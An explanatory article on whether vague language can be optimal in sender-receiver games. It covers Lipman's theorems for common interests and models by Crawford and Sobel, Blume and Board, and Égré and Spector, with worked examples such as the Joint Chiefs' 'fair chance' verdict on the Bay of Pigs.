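# Whether vague language can be optimal between parties with conflicting interests

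## What counts as vague language, and for whom could it be optimal?

Vague language uses words without sharp limits, such as "tall", "many" or "probably". Economists and philosophers study it with game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each party's result depends on what the other does. *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) proves that when two parties want the same thing, a precise language does at least as well as a vague one. In several models where their interests differ, some vagueness does better and conveys information that precise words would not. How far these results disagree depends on the definitions of "vague" and "optimal", which vary between papers.

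Early in 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. In a memorandum published in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, they listed the plan's shortcomings and concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". They had a number but preferred not to write "three out of ten", according to Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, an account of a talk on the episode. Friedman (2014), in *War and Chance*, recounts that senior officials cited the verdict repeatedly in the following weeks while debating whether to go ahead. Nobody can say exactly what they took it to mean. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants to put a number on "fair chance", the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, according to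 *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, and the median was 60%, twice the Chiefs' unwritten figure.

This looks like a blunder, but to be sure we would have to know what the Chiefs wanted Kennedy to do, what he would have done if they had told him "three in ten", and whether he would have believed them.

### The sender-receiver game

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model for such questions. One party, the sender, learns a fact called the state, t, usually a number between 0 and 1, and chooses a message, m. The other party, the receiver, sees m but not t, and picks an action, a, which affects them both. In the Cuban case, t could be the plan's true chance of success and a the amount of backing Kennedy gives it.

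In the version that Kellner and Le Quement (2017), in *Endogenous Ambiguity in Cheap Talk*, and many others use, the payoffs are quadratic:

- receiver: −(a − t)²
- sender: −(a − t − b)²

The receiver does best, with a payoff of zero, when the action equals the state, t. The sender wants an action higher by b, the bias. If t is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the receiver's ideal action is 0.3 and the sender's is 0.4. If the receiver picks 0.6, he loses 0.09 and she loses 0.04. Because losses grow with the square of the error, a receiver who is unsure of t does best to choose its average value given the message.

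The message m appears in neither formula, so this is a game of cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. As Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) point out in *Noisy talk*, a message in such a game gets its meaning only from how the sender uses it.

The sender's strategy is a rule that assigns a message to each state, and the receiver's strategy assigns an action to each message. The two strategies form an equilibrium if neither party could gain by changing only their own. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages tell the receiver nothing about the state and the receiver ignores them. If payoffs are quadratic and every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the receiver in this equilibrium always chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12 on average. If the language is also precise, babbling is the only equilibrium once b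 reaches 1/4.

A sender may also use a mixed strategy, choosing at random among several messages with set probabilities. De Jaegher and van Rooij's *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts* gives a small example that uses a table of payoffs and no bias parameter. Juliet either loves Romeo or is merely fond of him, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Romeo can act as a lover, act as a friend, or hedge between the two. Juliet's payoff comes first in each cell.

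| | Romeo acts as a lover | Romeo acts as a friend | Romeo hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet loves him | 3, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Juliet is fond of him | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 2 |

Complete honesty is not an equilibrium here, because if Romeo believed every "I love you", a merely fond Juliet would say it too and get 1 instead of 0. If they babble, Romeo always hedges. In an equilibrium between these extremes, a Juliet in love always says "I love you", and a fond Juliet says it half the time and "I like you" the other half. When Romeo hears "I love you", he puts the chance that it is true at two thirds. Acting as a lover is then worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 to him, the same as hedging, so he is willing to do each half the time. This makes a fond Juliet indifferent between her two messages, since both give her zero on average. Averaged over both states, Romeo gets 2.25, compared with 2 from babbling, and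 Juliet gets 0.75, compared with −0.5.

De Jaegher and van Rooij have reservations about this equilibrium. Each party is indifferent, yet has to randomise at exactly the rate that keeps the other indifferent, and it is hard to see why real people would do this. Still, in this equilibrium an "I love you" that does not always mean love serves both sides better than silence.

### Four things that go by the name of vagueness

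Philosophers usually start from borderline cases. For example, whether a man of 180 cm is tall has no absolute answer, even if we know his exact height (Égré 2026, in *Vagueness*). The ancient paradox of the heap also depends on borderline cases. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if that is so, we can remove grains one at a time until a single grain still counts as a heap. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, insists that any theory of vagueness has to deal with this absurdity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 explanation that "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". The problem remains even when we know everything about the grains.

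It is not obvious how to model vagueness in a game. Lipman counts a word as precise if it describes a well-defined set of objects. If the sender follows a rule that assigns one message to each state, every message is precise, because it describes the set of states in which she sends it. The natural place to look for vagueness is therefore in mixed strategies, where she chooses between messages at random. Suppose the possible heights are 180, 185 and 190 cm, and the only words are "short" and "tall". A sender who always calls 180 "short" and 190 "tall", but tosses a coin over 185, leaves the receiver unsure whether "tall" covers 185.

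In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) think this test identifies something other than vagueness. Someone who sees a square and calls it a "rectangle" or a "rhombus" at random is using a mixed strategy, but neither word is vague, and a square is a clear case of both. They distinguish "making vague use of a word" from "making use of a vague word". On their account, "tall" is vague because it means "at least as tall as some threshold" and leaves the threshold open, regardless of how a speaker uses it. Lipman agrees that his approach cannot draw this distinction, but he doubts that it exists, because he doubts that words mean anything apart from how people use them. The philosopher Jens Kipper also rejects the mixed-strategy definition. In a talk whose abstract appears in the University of Rochester's *Why Vagueness Persists but Doesn't Proliferate in Natural Language*, he proposes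 to model vagueness as a range of states in which senders hardly signal at all, between two ranges in which they do.

Whether vague language can be optimal depends partly on how vagueness is defined. Lipman's theorems concern mixed strategies and one close variant. Égré and Spector argue that a vague word can give a listener more information than any precise alternative. This seems to contradict Lipman, but their result concerns words with open thresholds, and they say that both results can be true.

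In Lipman's sense, "between 20 and 40 per cent" is a precise answer, though many people would call it vague. It is less informative than "30 per cent", but its limits are sharp and known to everyone. De Jaegher and van Rooij call this generality, and in plain language such a message is imprecise. Sobel and Crawford's biased senders produce messages of this kind, since in equilibrium they reveal only which of several intervals contains the state. Confusingly, Sobel and Crawford describe this as introducing noise into the signal. *Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) distinguishes such messages from its own subject because they leave nothing open to interpretation. The sender knows exactly how the receiver will respond, and the receiver knows exactly which states the message covers.

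Blume and Board call a language vague if the same message does not always lead to the same interpretation. The sender picks a message m between 0 and 1. The receiver never sees m. He gets an interpretation q, drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on m with variance σ². If m is 0.3 and σ is 0.1, his interpretation will fall between 0.2 and 0.4 about two times in three. Responses to the Good Judgment poll on "fair chance" vary in this way, with a much larger σ.

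Blume and colleagues use a cruder kind of noise. With probability ε, the receiver gets a random message unrelated to the one the sender chose, and he cannot tell when this has happened. They say such errors can arise in conversation when the speaker chooses the wrong words, or when the listener mishears or misunderstands, and they connect misunderstanding with vague words in particular. One of the original examples of useful noise was a carrier pigeon that sometimes fails to arrive, and De Jaegher and van Rooij find it very difficult to connect such models to anything people do with ordinary words. The best candidate they can find is irony, which listeners sometimes miss, but they would class that as ambiguity rather than vagueness.

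Kellner and Le Quement study messages whose probabilities of use are unknown. Before she speaks, their sender draws a ball from an urn that holds red and blue balls in a proportion nobody knows. Suppose the state lies in an interval that she has divided into a lower and an upper part. If the ball is red, she sends message A for the lower part and B for the upper. If it is blue, she swaps them. The receiver, who does not see the ball, learns the interval but cannot put odds on which part contains the state. This matters only if he is averse to ambiguity, meaning that he dislikes acting on unknown probabilities. Kellner and Le Quement assume that he judges each action by the worst average payoff it could give him under any mixture of balls. A receiver who simply treated the urn as half red and half blue would act as if the sender had told him only the interval.

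"Ambiguity" in this sense is a term from decision theory. It has little to do with ambiguity in linguistics, where a word like "bat" is ambiguous because it has two separate meanings.

### Having a vague language and choosing a vague message

The Joint Chiefs wrote "fair chance" when they could have written "three in ten". Whether that choice was optimal is a separate question from whether English is better off having phrases like "fair chance" at all.

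Blume and Board distinguish vagueness in the language from vagueness in how the sender uses it. The language in their model is noisy, and no player chooses the noise. The sender does choose her message, and they call her intentionally vague when she does not send the one the receiver would prefer, given how he responds to messages. In their simplest game the state is either 0 or 1. Suppose the high state has probability 3/4, and b and σ are both 1/2. In the high state the sender sends 1. In the low state the receiver would like her to send 0, the message he can most easily tell apart from 1, but she sends about 0.26, which makes him more likely to mistake one state for the other. Blume and Board also find intentional vagueness in Crawford and Sobel's game, where the language itself is not vague. For some states, the sender in that game does not send the message that would bring the action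 closest to the true state.

A language may be good for both parties even though the speaker would abandon it if she could. Kellner and Le Quement observe in a companion paper, *Modes of ambiguous communication*, that a sender in the noisy game of Blume and colleagues would strictly prefer noise-free messages. De Jaegher and van Rooij make a similar point about Juliet. If Romeo cannot verify that her channel is unreliable, she can pretend that it is and send a clear "I love you" every time. He would then have no reason to believe her.

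### Optimal for whom, and when

With quadratic payoffs, the sender and receiver both prefer a more informative language if they choose it before learning the state. Suppose the receiver always responds with the average state given what he has heard. Let V be the variance in the state t that remains after the message, averaged over all the messages he might hear. Before anyone knows the state, his expected payoff is −V and hers is −V − b², where b is her bias. The bias lowers her payoff by b² whatever the language, because his errors average zero. Both therefore want V to be as small as possible, so a language that conveys more is a Pareto improvement in which both gain. The same calculation holds for noisy messages.

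The agreement can disappear once the sender has learned the state. Suppose t is 0.4 and b is 0.1, with all states equally likely beforehand. Under babbling, the receiver chooses 0.5, which is what the sender wants. If he knew the truth, he would choose 0.4 and she would lose 0.01. For her, the best language in that state is one that conveys no information. Anyone who calls a vague language optimal for the sender should say whether they mean before or after she learns the state.

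"Sender-optimal" can also mean something stronger. *Modes of ambiguous communication* uses the term for an equilibrium in which, whatever signal the sender receives, the outcome is the one she would have chosen if the decision were hers. This outcome may or may not suit the receiver.

The unknown urn makes the receiver cautious, which moves his action away from the average state, so the relation between −V and −V − b² no longer holds. Kellner and Le Quement show that both parties' expected payoffs can still rise, if these are calculated before the state is drawn and the receiver foresees his own cautious reaction. By the same measure, the receiver would do even better if he could respond to the same messages without caution, but the sender reveals as much as she does only because she expects him to be cautious.

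All these comparisons include only the payoffs of the adviser and the decision-maker. Wording that suited both the Joint Chiefs and the President could still have been bad for the men in the landing force. Even a Pareto improvement for the two parties can leave everyone else worse off, so showing that vagueness is optimal in one of these models doesn't show whether it was good for anyone else.

If b is zero, the two formulas are the same, so the sender and receiver agree on what is best in every state, both before and after the sender learns it.

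## Why can vagueness not help parties who want the same thing?

A sender with no bias has nothing to hide, so it seems she should speak as exactly as she can. Yet people who want the same thing still tell each other that a man is tall, or that dinner will be ready soon. The economist Barton Lipman has puzzled over this since 1999, and the full abstract of his current draft of *Why is Language Vague?*, from February 2025, is "I don't know." *Comments on Rubinstein's Economics and Language* (Lipman 1999) opens with an exchange from Jane Austen's *Emma* about whether a man is tall. Emma's father would say yes, Mr Knightley would say no, and Emma thinks him "just the happy medium". In *Language and Economics*, Lipman (2002) still knew of no other work on vagueness in economics. His argument has hardly changed since then.

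Lipman asks whether vague words can be more useful than every precise alternative, as van Deemter (2009) points out in *What Game Theory can do for NLG*. Nobody in this debate doubts that they are useful.

### One payoff, and too few words

Lipman's game is the sender-receiver game, except that both parties have the same payoff function, u(t, a), which can be any function of the state and the action, not only a quadratic one. The sender picks her message from a fixed list.

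If the list has a message for every state, the sender can tell the receiver exactly what she knows, and vagueness cannot improve on that. Lipman finds this case unrealistic because there are infinitely many heights, but only finitely many things that anyone could say about a height "in, say, less than a century". So he makes no assumption about the length of the list. The interesting case has fewer messages than states, so some information must be lost, either because the words cover broad categories with sharp limits or because their limits are blurred.

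In this model, blurred limits mean that the sender chooses between words at random. In a postscript to the 2025 draft, Lipman says he never considered this the right definition of vagueness, only one that fits in some respects. The sender in the earlier example calls 180 cm "short" and 190 cm "tall", and tosses a coin to decide which word to use for 185 cm. She could just as well toss the coin before she sees anyone, to choose between two complete rules that differ only in the word for 185 cm. Each rule is a pure strategy, meaning that it involves no randomness, and her mixed strategy is a lottery between the two.

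### Why the coin toss cannot help

Let V be the payoff both parties expect from a pair of strategies before anyone knows the state, and let V\* be the highest V any pair can give, whether or not its strategies are random. Lipman proves in Theorem 1 that if a pair of mixed strategies reaches V\*, then any pure strategy the sender might play under that pair, combined with any the receiver might play, is an equilibrium and also reaches V\*. He calls the proof "almost trivial".

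1. Hold the receiver's strategy fixed. The payoff from the sender's lottery is the average of the payoffs from the rules in it, weighted by their probabilities. This average is V\*, and no single rule can give more than V\*, because nothing can. So no rule can give less either, and each gives exactly V\*.
2. Replace the sender's lottery with any one of its rules. The pair still gives V\*. The same reasoning applies to the receiver's lottery, so we can replace that with any one of its rules too.
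3. Both strategies are now pure and still give V\*. If either party could gain by changing strategy, both would gain, since they share the payoff, and V would rise above V\*. That is impossible, so the pair is an equilibrium.

The last step is a special case of a result about potential games, in which a single function rises whenever a player makes a change that benefits that player. Yildiz's lecture slides, *Potential Games* (2024), include the result that any strategies that maximise this function form an equilibrium. When the players share a payoff, that payoff is such a function. Lipman shows that even if no pair of strategies reaches the highest payoff, which can happen when there are infinitely many strategies, pure strategies can come as close to it as mixed ones.

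In the example with three heights, the coin toss raises both parties' average loss. Suppose the heights are equally likely and each party's loss is the square of the receiver's error in guessing the height. When he hears "short", 180 is twice as likely as 185, so he guesses 181.7. When he hears "tall", he guesses 188.3. The average loss is 5.6. Because 185 is equally far from both guesses, the sender is indifferent between calling it "short" and calling it "tall". If she stops tossing the coin and always calls it "short", the average loss doesn't change while the receiver's guesses stay the same. But once he knows her new rule, he can guess 182.5 for "short" and 190 for "tall", which lowers the average loss to 4.2.

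Égré and Spector sum up Lipman's results by saying that vagueness "cannot be optimal". This is a little too strong. Theorem 1 shows only that vagueness is never better than the best precise strategy, and a random strategy sometimes ties with it. Égré and Spector imagine a mathematician who picks at random between writing "x ≤ y" and "y ≥ x", and readers lose nothing by that. Lipman says that vagueness will be strictly worse "except in unusual cases", which is plausible, since a random strategy ties only if every rule it might pick is among the best.

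The comparison is also only with the best precise language. A sender who calls everyone "tall" follows a precise rule, but her listener can do no better than guess 185 every time, for an average loss of 16.7. The coin-tossing sender's average loss is much lower. So two people who share a vague language may be better off than two who share a bad precise one.

Where interests differ, the proof fails at its last step, because a change that benefits one party may hurt the other. Juliet's half-honest "I love you" is a lottery between always telling the truth and saying "I love you" whatever she feels. Always telling the truth is not an equilibrium, and always saying "I love you" conveys no information, so the lottery achieves something neither rule can achieve in equilibrium. De Jaegher and van Rooij accept that this advantage disappears in a version of the game where Romeo and Juliet want the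 same thing.

Lipman leaves out cases where a sender is vague in order to hide something, because he doubts that they are the main reason language is vague. This seems right. Vague adjectives are among the first words that infants learn, according to van Deemter, and children understand many of their subtleties at 24 months. It would be odd if words like "big" and "little" were vague because of conflicts of interest.

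### Words that cut across what matters

A language can leave the listener unsure without any randomness. Suppose drizzle, downpour and sunshine are equally likely, and the listener only has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The sender uses message A for drizzle and sunshine, and message B for downpour. A is precise in that it covers exactly two states, but the listener only wants to know whether it will rain, and A lowers the chance of rain only from 2/3 to 1/2.

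Lipman's second definition of vagueness covers such cases. He calls two states equivalent if all the actions rank in the same order in both, as they do here in drizzle and downpour. A language is then precise if the sender never randomises and always uses the same message for equivalent states, and vague otherwise. By Theorem 2, if some pair of strategies reaches V\*, then some equilibrium reaches V\* with a language that is precise in this stricter sense.

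The proof starts from the pure equilibrium that Theorem 1 provides. If the sender uses different messages for drizzle and downpour, the receiver's two responses must be equally good in a drizzle, because otherwise the sender would always choose the message that brings the better response. Actions rank the same way in both states, so the responses must be equally good in a downpour too. The sender can therefore use one message for both kinds of rain without making either party worse off. Repeating this for every group of equivalent states gives a precise language that still reaches V\*.

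Égré and Spector don't think this definition describes vagueness. If someone asks whether Dana was born on a Monday or a Tuesday, "Dana is 28 years old" doesn't help, but it is irrelevant rather than vague. They have a point, and Theorem 2 matters more for extending the range of Lipman's argument than for explaining words like "tall".

### Mr X at the airport

In Lipman's main example, the sender has two words to describe Mr X, whom the receiver must fetch from the airport. Only the sender knows Mr X's height, t, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two other people are waiting, with heights drawn independently from the same range. The receiver can see who is taller than whom, but he cannot measure anyone, and he may ask only one person whether he is Mr X. Both parties get 1 if he picks the right person and 0 otherwise, so their expected payoff is the chance of success. Without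 any message, it is 1/3.

Mr X is the tallest of the three if both others are shorter, which has probability t². He is the shortest with probability (1 − t)², and in the middle with probability 2t(1 − t). For t = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32.

Suppose the receiver asks the tallest person when he hears "tall" and the shortest when he hears "short". The sender should then say "tall" whenever t² is greater than (1 − t)², that is, whenever t is above 1/2. The receiver's responses make sense too. Lipman shows that if a word covers all heights above some cutoff, the tallest person is always the best guess, and each step down the ranking is a worse one. The chance of success is the average of (1 − t)² over the lower half of the range and t² over the upper half. The halves mirror each other, so this is

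2 × ∫ t² dt, from t = 1/2 to t = 1, equals 2 × (1 − 1/8)/3 = 7/12, or about 0.583.

Apart from babbling, this is the only equilibrium in which the receiver doesn't randomise, so by Theorem 1 it gives the best possible language. Lipman was surprised that the cutoff stays at the median height regardless of how many people are waiting or how their heights are distributed. With nine other people waiting, the two words raise the chance of success from 0.1 to about 0.2.

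Lipman also describes an equilibrium in which the receiver sometimes chooses at random. The sender says "middling" for heights between about 0.21 and 0.79, and "extreme" for the rest. The receiver asks the person in the middle if he hears "middling", and tosses a coin between the tallest and the shortest if he hears "extreme". The success rate is about 0.43. Middling heights contribute about 0.257 of this, the integral of 2t(1 − t) between the two limits, and extreme heights contribute about 0.173, the integral of ½[t² + (1 − t)²] over the rest of the range.

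The words in this equilibrium are not vague, even though its randomness appears to lower the success rate. The sender follows a sharp rule, and only the receiver randomises. If he stops tossing his coin and always asks the tallest person on hearing "extreme", the success rate stays at 0.43, as the reasoning behind Theorem 1 would lead us to expect, but it then becomes easy to improve. The sender's best reply is to say "extreme" only for heights above 2/3, which raises the rate to 0.48. The receiver's best reply to that is to ask the shortest person when he hears the other word, which raises it to 0.56. When the sender moves her cutoff to 1/2, the rate reaches 0.583.

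A fairer test lets the sender use "tall" as people seem to use it, more often as height increases. Suppose she says "tall" with probability t and "short" otherwise. The receiver's best responses are still the tallest and the shortest person, and they succeed exactly half the time. This vague "tall" is much better than silence, which succeeds 1/3 of the time, and somewhat worse than a sharp "tall", which succeeds 7/12 of the time. It does worse than the sharp one only because she sometimes calls a man in the lower half "tall" or one in the upper half "short".

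### The everyday defences

Lipman considers several reasons why real people need vague words and argues that none can be turned into a standard model in which vague language does better than precise language.

Perhaps the most obvious objection is that we cannot measure heights exactly. Someone who has only glimpsed Mr X may not know on which side of a sharp line he falls. Lipman answers by letting t stand for the glimpse instead of the height. Each glimpse gives the sender probabilities for Mr X's height, and the theorem then applies to glimpses, so the best language sorts them into sharp categories. Van Deemter replies in the same way to the example of a thermometer that shows 39.82 °C and may be slightly wrong. The doctor can report the middle of the likely range, which is not vague.

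The mathematics is correct, but Lipman can call the language precise only because he judges it by what the speaker observes. Suppose the speaker says "tall" whenever a man looks taller than 175 cm to her, and her impressions are off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Her rule has a sharp cutoff when applied to her impressions, but she will call a man of 178 cm "tall" about 73% of the time and a man of 172 cm "tall" about 27% of the time. To anyone who knows the men's real heights, her "tall" looks just like a vague word with borderline cases.

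Lipman accepts the objection that people don't have exact probabilities in their heads. But he says that giving the sender a set of probabilities for each possibility, as some models do, would not make vagueness optimal, because the best language would then sort those sets into sharp categories.

Lipman's answer about context is more convincing. "Tall" can describe both a two-foot newborn and a seven-foot basketball player without being vague, because the cutoff could be 15 inches for newborns and 6 foot 10 for professional players. As long as both parties know which context they are in, the theorem applies to each context separately. Égré and Spector, who disagree with Lipman about much else, also distinguish context dependence from vagueness. The word "I" refers to different people depending on who is speaking, but it is not vague once we know the speaker, whereas "tall" remains vague even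 when we know we are talking about basketball players.

Lipman argues that our inability to remember a cutoff for every context only matters if a vague meaning is easier to remember than a sharp one, and he knows of no model in which it is. Existing models of complexity would lead people to use fewer words, but the theorems already hold for any number of words. Van Deemter makes a similar point about effort. "A high fever" takes less effort to say than "39.82 degrees", but so does "forty degrees". We also don't need vagueness to convey that a reading is worrying, since "obese" does that and has a sharp medical definition, a body mass index above 30.

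This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question. Lipman thinks it obvious that talking would be harder if we banned vague words, and the lack of a model is not evidence that vague words take as much effort as precise ones. Experiments haven't settled the question either. In *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness*, Green and van Deemter tried to separate the benefits of vagueness itself from those of features that tend to accompany it, and they report that its benefits for hearers and readers are hard to find.

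The defence from learning starts with a population that has a sharp cutoff between "short" and "tall". A newcomer can learn the cutoff only by watching how others use the words. She soon learns that people under 5 foot 5 are short and people over 6 foot 6 are tall, but unless she is very lucky, she never finds out where the line is. The word she has learned is therefore vague, and as new speakers replace old ones, the whole language becomes vague. Lipman sees some appeal in this argument for words like "nice" or "red", but he objects that she could look up "tall" in a dictionary and measure people's heights.

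That is his weakest answer, because people don't carry tape measures, and a definition in centimetres is of little use to someone who has to judge by eye. With colours, people also see differently. Van Deemter's *Vagueness Facilitates Search* cites evidence that pigment in the eye varies between people with normal sight, so that one of them can tell apart two shades that look the same to another. Franke argues in *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited* that such differences, together with different histories of learning, naturally make words vague across a population. This is consistent with the theorems, since a vague language can result naturally from how people learn and see and still be worse than a precise one that they have no means of agreeing on. But if they can't agree on a precise language, the prevalence of vague language is much less of a puzzle.

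We also don't know exactly how other people use their words. Lipman models this by letting the sender's usage depend on something that only she observes and that doesn't affect anyone's payoff, such as where she grew up. By Theorem 2, the sender and receiver could do at least as well if she ignored it, but a speaker can hardly ignore her upbringing at will.

Finally, a word may cover two dimensions at once. If the sender knows both the height and the weight of Mr X, the best way to use two words might be to divide people sharply into "large" and "small", and "large" would then have no sharp limit in height alone. Lipman replies that such a language would still be precise about combinations of height and weight, whereas real language isn't, and that "tall", "thin" and "bald" each concern only one dimension. "Bald" is a doubtful example, since it depends on where the hair is as well as how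 much there is, but "tall" is enough to support his point.

### The model, not the world

If Lipman's theorems described real language, every known society would have put up with an avoidable loss for thousands of years. He finds that far-fetched, so he doesn't conclude that people should stop saying "tall". He jokes in a footnote that living in a country which never managed to adopt the metric system might undercut this argument, and people can indeed get stuck with an inferior convention that nobody can change alone. The coin-tossing sender and her listener are also in an equilibrium, but they could leave it easily. She loses nothing by giving up the coin, and once she does, the receiver has reason to make a change that benefits them both. It is hard to believe that whole societies would never have found such an improvement if it were available.

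So Lipman blames "the model, not the world". In standard models, learning something always means learning that the state lies in some definite set. He suspects that people's view of the world is itself vague, rather than precise but vaguely expressed, and he knows of no model that captures this.

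## Can vagueness still be useful between parties who want the same thing?

Several researchers have since departed from the standard models that Lipman blamed, and in their accounts vague language has some use even when both parties want the same thing. His theorems remain true, but each account drops an assumption behind them, for example that words have no meaning apart from their use, or that the receiver knows which words the sender can choose from.

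### Around forty guests

Suppose someone asks a woman how many people came to a party, and she didn't count them. Assume the answer is a multiple of ten from 0 to 80. She puts the probability of 40 at 64%, of 30 and 50 at 16% each, and of 10, 20, 60 and 70 at 1% each, and she rules out 0 and 80. If she says "forty", she has a 36% chance of being wrong. "Between 10 and 70" is certainly true, but it leaves out that she thinks 40 is by far the most likely. "Between 30 and 50" is more informative than that and has only a 4% chance of being false.

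Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, argue that "around 40" can be better than any of these. On their account it means "within y of 40", and nothing fixes y. The receiver treats y as a second unknown, with probabilities of its own. If x is the attendance and he hears "around n", his new probability for each value k follows the rule

P(x = k | "around n") ∝ P(x = k) × P(y ≥ |n − k|).

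Suppose he starts with all nine attendances equally likely, and y equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. An attendance of 40 fits all five values of y, 30 and 50 each fit four, and so on down to 0 and 80, which each fit one. These counts add up to 25, so he gives 40 a probability of 5/25, or 20%.

| Attendance | What she believes | What he believes after "between 10 and 70" | What he believes after "around 40" |
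|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64% | 14% | 20% |
| 30 or 50, each | 16% | 14% | 16% |
| 20 or 60, each | 1% | 14% | 12% |
| 10 or 70, each | 1% | 14% | 8% |
| 0 or 80, each | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Égré and colleagues compare the messages using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each value, they take the logarithm of the speaker's probability divided by the listener's, then average the results using her probabilities as weights. The divergence is zero if he ends up believing exactly what she does, and infinite if he rules out anything she considers possible. It is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70", 0.65 for "around 40", and infinite for every narrower interval, so "around 40" brings his beliefs closest to hers.

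The effect doesn't depend on what the receiver believed beforehand. "Around 40" always raises the odds of numbers near 40 relative to numbers further away, whereas "between" leaves the relative odds of the numbers it covers unchanged. If the sender thinks no number in her range is more likely than the others, "between" is the better choice. Égré and colleagues also simulated senders who usually pick the better message, talking to receivers who consider why they picked it. With possible values from 0 to 8, a sender whose beliefs ran from 1 to 7 with a peak at 4 said "around 4" 66% of the time at first, and 94% of the time after several rounds in which each side took the other's reasoning into account. For a sender with flat beliefs over the same range, the figure fell from 15% to 6%.

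How much "around" helps depends on what the receiver wants to do. If he only has to guess the attendance and his loss is the square of his error, he guesses 40 after either "around 40" or "between 10 and 70", so the vague word doesn't help. If he wants to know whether more than 50 people came, the speaker puts the chance at 2%. He would put it at 29% after "between 10 and 70", at 24% after "around 40" and at zero after "between 30 and 50", which is the closest of the three. The measure ranks that last interval below "around 40" only because it gives an infinite penalty for ruling out a possible value. Égré and colleagues interpret this penalty as a form of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not say what they lack evidence for. That is a reasonable rule for assertions, but people often say things they are only 96% sure of.

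### Could she just report her beliefs?

The sender in this example always says "around 40" when she has these beliefs. Because she doesn't randomise, her language is precise in Lipman's sense, and Égré and Spector conclude that the two results are compatible. They reject his assumption that messages start out without meaning. English speakers have to use words that already have meanings, but in Lipman's game the two parties could settle on any sound, such as "blip", to convey exactly the beliefs in the table.

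Égré and Spector suspect that every vague word works better than its precise alternatives in some context. In their example, heights run from 150 to 200 cm in steps of five, and the threshold for "tall" is equally likely to be any of them. A receiver who hears "tall" then considers 200 cm eleven times as likely as 150 cm. The sender's own beliefs peak at 185 cm, so the receiver's beliefs match hers poorly, but any interval she could truthfully give would produce a worse match. Égré and Spector find the conjecture reasonable because they can choose both the context and the sender's beliefs, but that freedom also makes it a weak claim.

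In his 2025 postscript, Lipman replied that a word with a random threshold is, for his purposes, equivalent to a mixed strategy, whether the randomness comes from the speaker or from the world. His more important objection is that the sender could report her probabilities directly. If this took no effort, then by his theorem a language that sorted beliefs into sharp categories would do at least as well as one that includes "around". Égré and Spector concede this. They leave out sentences that state probabilities because these are cumbersome, and they accept that a full account would have to include the effort each message takes.

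The sender doesn't need to give the whole table. She could say "I'm 96% sure it was between 30 and 50". If the receiver spreads 96% evenly over those three values and the remaining 4% evenly over the other six, the divergence is 0.24, compared with 0.65 for "around 40". So the vague phrase is better only if the longer sentence is too much trouble, or if she can't put a number on her confidence. The second seems the better defence. Lipman himself doubts that people have such numbers, and quotes the statistician L. J. Savage on "the utter impracticality of knowing our own minds". He grants that his theorem describes reality badly here and says that this was his point all along. The two sides therefore have little left to disagree about except what words mean.

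A speaker's uncertainty can't explain every use of "around". A teacher who knows that 19 children came to class may still say "around 20", and a listener who inferred that 20 was the most likely number would be wrong. The teacher would be unlikely to say "around 18", which is just as close to 19, so the roundness of the number matters. Égré and colleagues suggest that round numbers may take less effort to use, but they leave this out of their model.

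### Words the sender may not have

A customer tells her tailor that she wants a red dress. If she knows the word "burgundy", she has ruled that shade out, but if she doesn't, she may want it. The tailor doesn't know whether she knows the word. *Vague language and context dependence* (Lim and Wu, 2023) uses this example to explain the model in *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009), where only the sender knows which messages are available to her. In Lipman's game, by contrast, the list of messages is fixed and both parties know it.

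In the simplest case the state t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and both parties lose (a − t)². The sender always has message A, and with probability p she also has message B. If she has both, she sends A when t is below a cutoff θ and B when it is above. If she has only A, she sends it whatever the state. In equilibrium

θ = (4p + √(9 − 8p) − 3) / 4p.

For p = 1/2, the cutoff is about 0.62. When the receiver hears B, he knows that t is above the cutoff and chooses 0.81. When he hears A, he doesn't know whether the sender chose it or had no other word available. He would choose 0.31 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so he compromises on 0.43. The sender follows a sharp rule based on both the state and her vocabulary, but A is still vague as a description of the state.

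Lipman responded to doubts about how other people use words by arguing that the sender could ignore whatever private quirk drives her usage. She can't ignore a limited vocabulary in the same way, because she can't send a word she doesn't have. Lipman says in the postscript that this model also escapes his objection about reporting beliefs directly.

Blume and Board prove that every optimal equilibrium of a common-interest game has such blurring, provided that every vocabulary containing the one guaranteed message has some chance of occurring. Suppose one type of sender had a word she never used. She could start using it for a few states, which would tell the receiver something new. His response to the word would change slightly, but his old response was the best one for the senders already using the word, so the change would hurt them very little and her gain would outweigh their loss. In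 an optimal equilibrium, senders therefore use all the words they have, and those with different vocabularies use the same word for different sets of states. In the abstract of the published version, *Language Barriers* (2013), Blume and Board call this indeterminacy of meaning "optimal".

Vagueness here is optimal only given that the sender may lack a word. With p = 1/2, the average loss is 0.061, compared with 0.083 if the sender says nothing useful. It would be 0.052 if the receiver could see which words she had, and 0.021 if she always had both words and he knew it. The meaning of A is blurred because the parties are making the best of a poor vocabulary, and both would prefer it to be precise.

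The sender may also be unsure what the receiver believes about her vocabulary. Blume and Board (2013), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, find that this uncertainty has a negligible effect on average payoffs when the two have common interests. Chiba (2020), in *Vagueness of Language*, extends the original analysis with a model in which both the state and the distribution it comes from are uncertain.

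### Words whose limits move with the context

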